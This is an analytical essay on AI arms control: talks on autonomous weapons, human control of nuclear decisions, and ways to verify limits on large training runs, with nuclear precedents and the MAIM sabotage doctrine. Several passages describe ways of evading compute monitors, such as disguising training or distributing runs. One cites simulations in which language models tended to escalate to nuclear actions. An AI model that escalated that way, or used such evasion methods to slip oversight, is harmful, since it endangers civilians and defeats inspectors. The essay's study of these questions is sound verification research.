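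The number of states ready to negotiate from the draft rose from over 40 to over 70 during the week the experts met in March, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. On 4 September the experts adopted a report by consensus, after American and Russian diplomats had spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the last day, IANS reports. The revisions removed requirements for predictable and reliable operation and for people to review targets identified by AI, as well as references to design and development. The report still states that human control and judgement are necessary for compliance with the law.

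France told the September meeting that several subjects needed more work, including legal reviews of modified systems and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission. The United States agreed that the experts needed more time on how and when to review modifications. This is a serious gap for a machine whose role depends on its software, because an army could review a drone as a remotely piloted weapon and later install a program that chooses targets.

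The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so its votes show how few governments are opposed. The figures come from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) and The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
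| 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| 2026 (committee vote) | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against the 2026 text, which called for negotiations. China abstained. The United States had voted for the milder 2023 resolution, so its opposition has hardened, the texts have become more demanding, or probably both.

The CCW's Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating binding rules. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by objecting to the role of observers, and delegates did not finish until early on 21 November. They gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding agreement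 was still possible. The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity.

Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Accounts differ on where France and Germany stood. IBTimes UK lists them among those seeking a timetable for binding rules, while Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, relaying The Guardian, lists them among the opponents. France's position may explain the confusion, since it said in September that it was willing to negotiate an instrument but also ready to accept a weaker mandate if others would not agree.

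Supporters could leave the CCW and write a treaty without the opponents, as the countries behind the 1997 landmine ban did. South Africa, India and South Korea warned in September against splitting the talks. The choice is harder than it was for landmines, because several of the countries most likely to build autonomous weapons would stay outside the treaty.

### Limits on use and limits on possession

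Supporters of a treaty often cite the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. It bans laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, but armies still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. The protocol shows that states can ban one purpose of a widely used technology without inspections. But few armies badly wanted to blind enemy soldiers, whereas many want drones that jamming can't stop.

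A limit on possession would be much harder to verify for autonomous weapons than for missiles. Inspectors can count drones, but the count doesn't show how many can choose their own targets. States could avoid this problem by limiting all armed drones above a certain range or payload, as the INF Treaty covered both conventional and nuclear missiles. But they would then also have to give up drones flown by people, which no army fighting a war like Ukraine's is likely to accept.

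A limit on use doesn't require counting programs. ICRC (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and allowing the rest to attack only objects that are military by nature. They could attack a tank, for example, but not a bridge that an army happens to be using. These limits could reduce how many decisions depend on context, since software can recognise the shape of a tank more easily than it can tell whether a man with a rifle is surrendering.

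However, investigators of a drone strike may be unable to tell whether the rule was broken. Debris from an anti-satellite test proves that the test took place, but a soldier's body and the wreckage of a drone don't show whether a pilot or a program selected him as the target. The drone's memory might show this if it survived, as might the operator's records, but the army that launched the drone controls those records.

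Rules about where and when armies may use such weapons would be easier to check. If a rule banned all small attack drones in towns, investigators would not have to find out what software a drone carried, as they would if it banned only armed drones with target recognition. The broader rule would restrict armies more, but it would also protect civilians from drones flown by human pilots. Even without verification, armies have some reason to follow limits on area and duration, because a drone that wanders can attack their own troops.

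### Human control over nuclear weapons

Software could also influence the use of nuclear weapons by interpreting warnings or recommending a response, without firing anything. The United States has promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France have made similar promises. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

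A 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, calls these promises welcome but too vague. Suppose an automated system collected all the satellite and radar data and gave the president one confident recommendation. The president would still make the decision, but would know only what the system had reported. People also tend to trust computers too much, a habit known as automation bias.

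The article describes a false alarm from November 1979, when a training tape somehow ended up in an American warning computer. The tape simulated an attack realistically, so someone had to look beyond the sensor data to recognize the false alarm. An AI system judging only by that data would almost certainly have concluded that the attack was real.

Language models bring a further risk if officials consult them in a crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz, 2026) describes simulations by other researchers. In one, five models played leaders of imaginary countries. All five tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. A later study of 12 newer models found similar behaviour. These results are a reason for caution, although models may behave differently when advising a government than when playing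 a game.

The Texas National Security Review article argues that states are very unlikely to agree on limits to AI in nuclear settings, because such an agreement would be "fundamentally unverifiable". Satellites can detect a country building submarines and silos, but they can't detect it writing software. Inspectors on site would have to see the code actually running on a computer, and a determined government could disguise what that code was for.

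This conclusion weakens the case for some limits more than others. If two countries agreed not to use AI to track each other's missile submarines, the one that cheated might be able to destroy the other's forces in a first strike, so neither could safely rely on the other's promise. A country that secretly let software order a nuclear launch would gain much less and would risk starting a war by mistake. Governments therefore have their own reasons to keep a pledge of human control over launch decisions, and such a pledge can be useful without inspections.

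The pledges have not led to wide agreement on a common text. On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Britain and France, which had already promised human control, voted against it, as did Russia. The resolution also referred to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, and nuclear powers often resist having their arsenals discussed in those terms.

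### Confidence-building measures

States that can't verify a limit can still tell each other more about what they are doing. In September the United States suggested, as a confidence-building measure, that governments voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the laws of war to autonomous weapons. The December draft had encouraged states to share their methods of legal review, with exceptions for national security and commercial secrets. Such exchanges could show whether an army had a procedure for testing software updates, though not what software a particular drone carried.

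Other measures could help in a crisis. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on how their ships should signal and manoeuvre near each other, because they feared that a collision might start a fight. Navies could do something similar for uncrewed vessels by announcing where these will operate and naming an officer to call if one behaves strangely. If a drone crossed a border by mistake, its government could then explain quickly, although the neighbouring government might not believe it. American and Chinese officials have begun a wider dialogue on AI that could include such arrangements.

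Fujimoto and Benz, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, think it may be too early for AI arms control because governments are still working out how they want to use the technology. They recommend confidence-building measures in the meantime. Diplomats can't write a checkable rule about a neural network until someone knows what to measure, and Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to take a leading part in developing verification methods.

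Fujimoto and Benz take their example of a good measurement from the INF Treaty. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. AI has no equivalent test. Some researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a neural network do, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept. Even a perfect method could check only the program that a drone's owner handed over. Inspectors would also need to know that the drones in the field were running the same program, and that nobody would replace it after they left.

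## A limit on large training runs: what inspectors could check

Inspectors can't tell from looking at a drone whether its software has changed, but training a frontier model takes a great many chips and enough electricity for a town. Governments might therefore agree to monitor how companies build AI even if they can't agree on how armies use it. Daley sets out how such an agreement between the United States and China could work. Each country would declare in advance every training run above a set amount of compute and accept monitoring of it. Laboratories, cloud companies and owners of large computer clusters would keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed technical secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access if the two didn't match.

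The agreement would only give each country warning of the other's progress, without requiring either to stop or shrink a run. This makes it weaker than a cap but easier to accept. Daley thinks it could appeal to both governments if neither expected a small lead to last. A government that expected a permanent advantage from getting ahead would have little reason to warn its rival.

### Lessons from nuclear verification

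*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines whether the experience of nuclear inspectors offers hope for rules on large-scale AI training. Baker did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI. He reviewed agreements on proliferation, American and Russian arsenals, and nuclear tests, and found no known major failure by the strongest verification system of each type. That record is encouraging but limited, because few governments seem to have tried to cheat those systems on a large scale. Earlier, weaker safeguards repeatedly missed secret nuclear plants.

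Baker expected three main obstacles for AI: secrecy, cost and a lack of precedent. For each, he looked for a nuclear system that had worked despite a similar difficulty. On secrecy, Washington and Moscow told each other where their missile bases were, and other states let the IAEA put cameras near sensitive centrifuges. On cost, his rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards or less, if the rules covered only very large training runs. On precedent, the IAEA began with research reactors, later covered every declared plant in a country, and only began looking systematically for undeclared ones in the 1990s.

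He concluded that the obstacles would be manageable if engineers first developed affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and governments first started a limited system that they could expand quickly. This inference is reasonable for each obstacle separately but weaker for all of them together. A missile base has one purpose and no customers, while a data centre may serve banks, laboratories and an intelligence agency in the same week.

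### The size of a run

Daley gives no figure for the threshold. A convenient one is 10^26 operations, because the United States for a time required companies to report training runs above that size. The number of chips a run needs is

N = C / (r × t)

where C is the total number of operations, r is the number of useful operations each chip performs per second, and t is the length of the run in seconds.

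An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in a number format that developers commonly use for training. It is idle much of the time while data reaches it, so 4×10^14 is a more realistic rate. A 30-day run (about 2.6 million seconds) would need about 96,000 chips. Each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers, networking and cooling, for a total of about 135 megawatts (MW). A developer willing to wait a year would need only about 7,900 chips and 11 MW.

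Nvidia's newer B200 is a little over twice as fast as the H100. In the table, both chips are assumed to reach 40% of their peak speed, and the B200 is assumed to draw 2 kilowatts in all. The last row shows the result if the developer also switches to a less precise number format that doubles the speed, as some developers already do for much of their training.

| Chip | Useful operations per second | 30-day run | One-year run |
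|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 4×10^14 | 96,000 chips, 135 MW | 7,900 chips, 11 MW |
| B200 | 9×10^14 | 43,000 chips, 86 MW | 3,500 chips, 7 MW |
| B200, less precise arithmetic | 1.8×10^15 | 21,000 chips, 43 MW | 1,800 chips, 3.5 MW |

By the same arithmetic, Grok 4's training run, which Epoch AI estimates took 246 million H100-hours, used about 3.5×10^26 operations, so xAI would have had to declare it. Epoch AI put the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026 at about 946 MW. The 30-day run on H100s would use about a seventh of that capacity, and the one-year run about a hundredth. A company that already owns a giant data centre could therefore train above the threshold without building anything new.

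### What outsiders can see

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the equipment that removes this heat makes a data centre recognisable from above. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellite surveillance reliably finds data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A site of that size can fit into a building of 2,000 square metres, but it needs large cooling equipment that few buildings of that size would have. A site with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels, and a cluster of 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

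The 10 MW figure comes from a single open study. Its image classifier found every facility above that size in its sample and missed the four smaller ones, the largest of which drew 3.2 MW. Intelligence agencies may do better. If the figure is about right, satellites would detect a new site built for any of the 30-day runs in the table. They would only just detect one built for a year-long run on H100s, and would probably miss one that used B200s.

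Electricity supply is another clue to the location of large data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that transmission lines to big industrial users are visible even in public satellite images. It suggests that inspectors might visit all aluminium smelters, which need comparable amounts of power, to check that nobody has turned one into a secret data centre. Utility records can also reveal a customer whose demand hardly changes between day and night, but cryptocurrency mines have the same pattern, and officials have counted 137 of them in the United States.

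None of this shows what a data centre is computing, or whether anyone there is training a model. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, and many of them have nothing to do with AI. Satellite images can help inspectors decide where to ask questions.

### Counting the chips

An inventory of chips would start at the factories. Few companies make advanced chips or the machines for producing them, and only three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored site and halt production at any factory that inspectors cannot track.

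Chips already sold are harder to count. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but it has matched only 15% of the total to particular buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving around a million untraced. If these were all H100s and one government held them, they would be enough for ten 30-day runs at once, but they probably belong to many owners.

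Software can help check where a chip is. A server at a known location sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with a code that proves its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the server. The owner can make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but not closer. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

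Nvidia sells a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that reports which chips a customer has and where they are. At the end of November 2026 the company said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use it and would check customers' sites after delivery. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is about half a per cent of the world total. Smugglers would have no reason to install the tool, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* reports that it can't find smuggled chips by itself and sends no data directly to Nvidia.

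The United States Congress has been considering a Chip Security Act that would make location checks compulsory. The semiconductor industry's association called the requirements untested and possibly unworkable. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account.

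These checks serve American export controls, which China never accepted. A joint inventory would also have to include chips made in China and smuggled chips whose owners might not want to declare them. China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give Washington access to its chips, and Nvidia denies that they could (TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*).

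### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to establish what the owners used them for. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide this into checking that declared work happened as described and checking that no other large job ran. For the second task, they propose that inspectors estimate how much computation the chips could have done, subtract the declared work, and ask about the remainder.

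The accounts would have to be very accurate. A year-long run above the threshold needs 7,900 H100s, about 4% of the chips at a site with 200,000, so a 4% error could hide the whole run. The IAEA has the same difficulty at large reprocessing plants.

**Power readings.** The operator's software can't alter a power meter outside the chip. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained models, answered requests or did work unrelated to AI. Their program distinguished these three activities with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. Training is recognizable mainly because the chip's power use changes briefly whenever it updates the model's weights.

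Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training as ordinary use. Once trained on examples of disguise, the detector caught three of the four at least 99% of the time, even when those examples did not include the method being tested. It caught the fourth between 48% and 88% of the time, or at least 98% with an extra rule. Each disguise also slowed training, by 28% to 69%, so anyone cheating this way would have needed more chips or time. The results come from one chip in a laboratory, and a determined government would probably look for better disguises.

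Power readings are much less informative about how much work a chip has done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) examined this in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, using measurements on the older A100. The energy a chip spends on each operation depends heavily on the kind of arithmetic, which the operator chooses. Under worst-case assumptions, inspectors using only a power meter could not rule out hidden work as large as everything the chip could have done openly. If they could also repeat the declared work under the same conditions, the most work that could be hidden fell to a small fraction, though still somewhat larger than the 4% in the example above.

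**Usage logs.** The operator of a data centre could falsify its logs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes recording devices on every cable that connects the building to the outside world. For each piece of data, the device computes a hash, a short code that doesn't reveal the data but changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors receive only the hashes. Later they pick some at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to the inspectors. If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing this.

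A passive splitter in the optical fibre lets the operator see everything the device sends to the inspectors, so neither side has to trust the other's electronics. The system would not prevent a secret run inside the building, but it would make it hard to send the finished model out over the network. Guards or cameras would still be needed to stop someone carrying it out on a drive. Cankaya and colleagues have published a design but have not built the device. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

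**Re-computation.** Inspectors can test a declared run by repeating parts of it. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientists' training runs, works roughly as follows:

1. The developer divides the run into short segments and saves the model's weights at the start and end of each.
2. The developer publishes a hash of the saved weights, and after that can't change them unnoticed.
3. A random draw, which nobody could have predicted before the hash was public, selects some segments.
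4. The checker loads the weights from the start of a selected segment, repeats the training steps on the same data, and compares the result with the weights saved at the end.

Small differences are normal, because chips don't always round numbers the same way. If a fraction p of the segments is false and the checker repeats k of them, the probability of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 1% of the segments false, 300 checks give a 95% chance. In a run of 100,000 segments, that is only 0.3% of the work.

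Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, tested a related method on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. At the largest size, the method lengthened training by at most 19%. Kimi K3 has about 1,400 times as many parameters as the largest model they tested. They designed the method to help scientists trust one another's results, and a state would have more resources for cheating than a dishonest researcher.

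Operators may claim that their chips are only answering customers' questions, so inspectors also need a way to test that claim. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method of recomputing a model's declared answers. In tests on three models, it reliably detected changes when the checker's equipment closely matched the operator's. With a mixture of equipment, it still found large changes but sometimes missed the smallest. Recomputation can confirm only what the operator has declared, so inspectors have nothing to recompute if a run is not declared.

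**Attestation by the chip.** A chip can sign a record of the software it has run. Many commercial chips already have some of the necessary security features. Baker and colleagues think this approach could eventually give the clearest view of how operators use their chips. But both sides would have to trust the manufacturer. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that concluded that no single method gives enough assurance against a capable adversary who tampers with a chip during design or manufacture. Governments might also have to replace older chips that lack the security features.

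### Inspectors and staff

Inspectors inside a building would recognise a data centre at once from its server racks and cooling equipment. They could count the chips, install meters and cameras, and check that no cable bypassed the recording devices. Scher and Thiergart suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that inspectors could then exempt sites with too few chips, or the wrong kind, for a large run. If doubts remained about a site, the last resort would be to switch it off. Inspectors could easily confirm that it was off, but its owner and customers would lose the use of it.

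People who work on a secret run may report it. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification, and note that governments could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews without new technology. If 200 people know about a run and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. In reality their decisions are not independent, because a government can choose loyal staff and threaten all of them at once.

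| Check | What it can show | What it can miss | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | A large data centre | What it computes; sites below about 10 MW | In use |
| Chip inventory and location checks | Where known chips are | Smuggled and undeclared chips | Nvidia's tool covers over 100,000 chips |
| Power readings at the chip | Whether it is training a model | How much hidden work it does | Researchers have tested single chips |
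| Network logs | Data entering and leaving | A run whose results stay inside | Design only |
| Re-computation | That a declared run took place | Runs nobody declared | Tests on models of up to 2 billion parameters |
| Chip attestation | The software each chip ran | Tampering by the manufacturer | Some features on sale |
| On-site inspection | Number of chips, cables and seals | Sites nobody knows about | Nuclear precedents only |
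| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret sites and runs | Loyal or frightened staff | Needs no new technology |

### Physical markers, then and now

The Belfer report's phrase "few if any physical markers" was fair in 2017. That year, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They trained their larger version on eight chips in three and a half days, using no more electricity than an office could supply.

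Exceeding 10^26 operations in a month now requires a data centre that other countries can see from space, though a slower training run could be harder to spot. Finding a data centre is less informative than finding a uranium enrichment plant, which has few possible purposes. Governments find new data centres all the time and expect most of them to be serving customers.

### Objections to a compute threshold

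A country might spread a run over many sites so that none of them looks large enough. The 135 MW run would need 13.5 MW at each of ten sites, which satellites should still find, but only 1.35 MW at each of a hundred. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that progress in distributed training weakens the case for exempting small clusters. The agreement could count connected sites as one and treat jobs with a common owner as a single run. The sites would also have to exchange a lot of data, which network monitoring might detect. These measures work better for sites that inspectors know about than for secret ones.

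The threshold would also go out of date, because developers need less compute each year for the same performance. If the requirement falls threefold a year, a 30-day run that needs 135 MW today will need less than 10 MW in under two and a half years. If it falls sixfold a year, the run will reach that level in about a year and a half. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as the threshold came down, the search for hidden sites would fail well before the monitoring of known chips. The proposals they compare would prohibit runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A 30-day run at the lowest limit needs fewer than 1,000 H100s.

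This is a severe problem for an agreement meant to keep everyone from acquiring a particular dangerous capability. It matters less for Daley's, which is about strategic surprise. The leading developers have so far used efficiency gains to build better models rather than smaller data centres, so their most important runs would probably remain large. Both governments could revise the number regularly, but each revision would reopen the negotiation.

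Developers can also improve a model after the main training run, for example by giving it more computing time to reason about each question. Daley accepts this and treats training compute as a warning sign rather than a measure of what a model can do. Intensive use of a model also takes chips, so the same monitors could record it. But they would be watching ordinary commercial services as well as training.

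Timing may be the hardest objection to answer. If inspectors discover a run after the developer has finished and copied the model, Daley writes, they provide "information, not a warning". A 30-day run could end within the month the IAEA allows itself to detect the loss of separated plutonium. A year-long run leaves more time but is much harder to see. Building a large data centre usually takes longer than either, so inspectors would have some notice if the site was new. For existing sites, Daley wants continuous monitoring during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties agreed in advance, such as extra inspections or loss of access to the other country's market.

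### Why better monitoring may not help

Monitoring that shows whether a country is complying may also reveal how quickly it can gather computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Designers of verification systems therefore try to release as little information as possible. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes a system in which an AI auditor reads the secret material inside protected hardware and answers only true-or-false questions about it. A limit on the number of questions keeps the leak to about 80 bits per session, roughly ten characters of text, which is far too little to steal a model. An inspector could still learn something useful from a well-chosen question.

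Daley doubts that such limits would be enough, because pieces of information that are harmless on their own can reveal a secret together. A series of routine reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and power data, they might show when its next model is due. The inspected country also has to worry about what better AI systems could extract from the stored records years later.

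Daley argues that better monitoring can make agreement harder. A country that fears what others will infer from its data gives them less of it, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. The other country then asks for more access, which increases the fear. Daley proposes letting the inspected country verify exactly what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, but he admits that nobody knows whether this can work against a hostile state.

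No government has negotiated such an agreement, so the argument is a prediction. The covers that American and Russian crews put over their warheads are a partial counterexample, since they satisfied both sides for years. But those inspectors learned one number per visit, while computer records accumulate and are easy to search.

Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification suggests that engineers can't decide by themselves whether verification is "adequate". Tests can establish how often an instrument fails and what an evasion would cost, but how much remaining risk to accept is a political judgement, as it was in the 1963 dispute over test-ban inspections. The same would apply to a compute threshold. If 1% of a run's segments are false, re-computing 300 segments gives a 95% chance of detection, and re-computing about 690 gives 99.9%. A government would have to judge which level to demand,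 and whether an undeclared run on 7,900 chips is a serious threat or a tolerable gap.

Opponents of an agreement can exploit this by presenting every imaginable way of cheating as proof that verification is impossible. Some of their examples will expose real defects, and it may be hard to tell which. Daley recommends that American and Chinese specialists begin testing monitoring methods together before their governments take positions. They would use agreed assumptions about how a cheat would behave and publish the error rates where they safely can. Similar preparation for the nuclear test ban took two decades, whereas a compute threshold could need replacing within two or three years at the rates of progress above.

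## Plans for AI borrowed from nuclear arms control

Declaring large training runs would warn rivals but leave the ownership of laboratories unchanged. Some proposals for AI go much further, and many of these copy what governments did, or tried to do, about the atomic bomb. They therefore rely on assumptions about materials, facilities and owners that may not hold for AI.

### A single owner

In early 1946 only the United States could make atomic bombs, and officials in Washington knew this would not last. The State Department asked a group of advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, how the world might control the technology. The advisers doubted that inspectors could police national nuclear programmes, because a country with its own enrichment plant could quickly switch it to making weapons. They proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run the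 dangerous plants itself. This would have made inspection simpler, because any enrichment plant that did not belong to the authority would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations that June, added two conditions. No country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

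Some AI researchers want an international laboratory, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics centre. Most proposals would only pool research. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, is closer to the Baruch Plan. It proposes a consortium that would build the most advanced AI and whose member states would forbid anyone else to do so.

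Baruch's plan relied on a scarce material and on the absence of a nuclear industry. No company sold nuclear electricity in 1946, and the United States government owned its bomb plants, so it could have handed them over. AI chips are somewhat like the scarce material, but companies own most of the rest of AI. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports that firms built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 and governments built two.

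The main objection to a monopoly is that rivals would attack it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Satellites could easily find its desert compound, and China would not wait for it to succeed. A consortium that included China would answer this objection, since China would have no reason to attack its own project. But the members would then face the 1946 dispute over who goes first. Either the leading country hands over its models before it knows the others have stopped, or the others stop while the leader keeps its models.

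### An inspection agency

The IAEA, which opened in 1957, was more modest. It left nuclear plants with their national owners and combined inspections with help in using nuclear energy. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has proposed an equivalent for AI. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders wrote that projects to build superintelligence would probably need something like the IAEA, with the power to inspect any project above a certain level of capability or compute.

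Klyman and Piliero object that nuclear inspectors can rely on a distinction between peaceful and harmful uses that AI lacks. A power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium, but an AI system that helps chemists design medicines could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Klyman and Piliero overstate the contrast when they write that bomb-grade enrichment and reprocessing have no peaceful purpose. France reprocesses used fuel from its power stations, and some research reactors run on highly enriched uranium.

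People who want an agency can reply that its inspectors could count chips and check the size of training runs without judging what a model is for. They could treat an undeclared run as a violation whoever ordered it, much as the advisers of 1946 would have treated an enrichment plant. These checks could enforce a limit on the size of training runs, but they wouldn't help enforce a limit on what AI is used for, such as a ban on using it to design weapons.

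A bigger difficulty may be that an AI agency would have to begin by inspecting the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all frontier models. The IAEA mainly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers open only the civilian plants they choose. The IAEA can report violations to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China each have a veto there, which Baruch wanted to remove.

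### Restraint in return for access

Klyman and Piliero describe how the NPT's promise of civilian nuclear technology works in practice. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which receive reactor fuel and agree not to enrich uranium themselves.

AI companies already sell access to private models over the internet without handing over the weights, much as nuclear suppliers sell power companies fuel without centrifuges. A government could promise not to train models above a certain size and receive reliable access to the best ones in return. Most countries would give up little, because they cannot afford a frontier training run. But they would depend on a supplier that could cut off access during a quarrel. Iran has long cited unreliable foreign suppliers as a reason to enrich its own uranium.

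Hendrycks and colleagues also propose "nonproliferation", which would keep advanced chips from terrorists and small hostile states by treating the chips "like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need a licence naming the buyer, and owners would report every resale. Inspectors would visit data centres, and a chip could disable itself if moved across a border without authorisation. This resembles the export controls that nuclear suppliers adopted after India's 1974 test more than the NPT, since countries without the chips would get nothing in return.

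Klyman and Piliero doubt that such controls can contain AI, because nobody can take back a model once it is published. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that governments can control the hardware, which largely determines what a model can do. They cite a correlation of more than 95% between the compute used for training and performance on standard tests. This correlation supports controls on anyone seeking the newest capability, but it is a poor guide to how long the controls would last, because the compute needed for any given capability keeps falling.

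The NPT is also a weak model for restraining the countries that matter most for AI. In return for other states forgoing nuclear weapons, the recognised nuclear powers promised only to pursue disarmament, and they still have their weapons. A similar AI treaty that exempted the leading American and Chinese developers would slow the spread of frontier models without restraining anyone who builds them now.

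### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think rival states will restrain each other without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each superpower could still destroy the other after being attacked.

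A country that builds superintelligence could dominate every other country if it keeps control of the system, and would endanger everyone if it loses control. Its rivals cannot accept either result, so they will disable the project before it finishes. A government that expects this has much less reason to try to build superintelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly severe actions a rival could take against an AI developer. The rival would start by spying on the developer's messages and devices. It could then secretly sabotage the work, for example by corrupting the training data or making chips fail more often. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the developer might not notice. The next steps would be open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then missiles or bombs, and finally threats against targets that have nothing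 to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states reach an understanding against fortifying data centres, similar to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers agreed to restrict missile defences so that each remained open to retaliation. Data centres would also be difficult to defend. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground one would take three to five times as long to build and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, while hackers and disloyal staff could still get at it. They also propose putting large data centres far from cities.

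Nuclear deterrence threatens a response to an attack that nobody could miss, whereas MAIM threatens action before a rival builds superintelligence, so each government has to know how close its rivals are. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold objects that reliable observation is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues admit. If a government misses a dangerous project, the threat fails, and if it mistakes an ordinary project for a dangerous one, it may start a conflict needlessly.

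*Superintelligence Strategy* gives two answers. The first is that spying is easy, because a single unknown flaw in iPhones or in Slack, an office messaging program, would expose most AI companies. The second is that a state can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would let it spare data centres that only serve customers. Stolen messages could reveal a secret plan, but they may not show how capable an unfinished model is, since even its developers often learn that only by testing it. The second answer makes MAIM depend on verification, which it was supposed to do without. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium partly because nobody could verify it.

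Preventive attacks on nuclear programmes are a closer precedent than mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and colleagues mention Stuxnet, and also that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Neither Stuxnet nor the bombing of 2025 settled the dispute over Iran's programme. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but the United States and China do, and a government thinking about bombing a data centre in either country would have to consider the risk of nuclear retaliation.

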